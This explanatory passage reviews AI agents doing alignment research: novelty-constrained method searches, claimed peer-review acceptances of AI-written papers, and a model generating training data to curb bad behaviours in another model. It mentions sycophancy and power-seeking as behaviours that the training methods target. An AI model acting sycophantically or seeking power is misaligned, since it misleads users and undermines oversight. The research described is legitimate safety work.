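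Researchers can also push agents towards less familiar ideas. Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. With this requirement, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. Human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' methods were already about as novel without the requirement. In simulated conversations that tested the trained models, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

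### Claims of success

Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025 in which developers reported that AI systems had written papers good enough to pass peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

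An acceptance is weak evidence unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted. Reviewers are inconsistent, so a developer that submits many mediocre papers can expect some to get in. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

AI companies also report using their models to improve other models. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document describing the models doesn't mention this. Without knowing what the researchers did, we can't tell whether the model chose the approach or followed instructions.

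Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in more detail. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, which used only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on simulated tests of bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

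People had chosen the ten behaviours, built the tests and set rules for rejecting solutions with unwanted side effects. The system could create data but could not propose new training methods. Its best solution was the one that scored highest on those tests, whereas Anthropic's full training had to prepare the model for much more than these ten behaviours.
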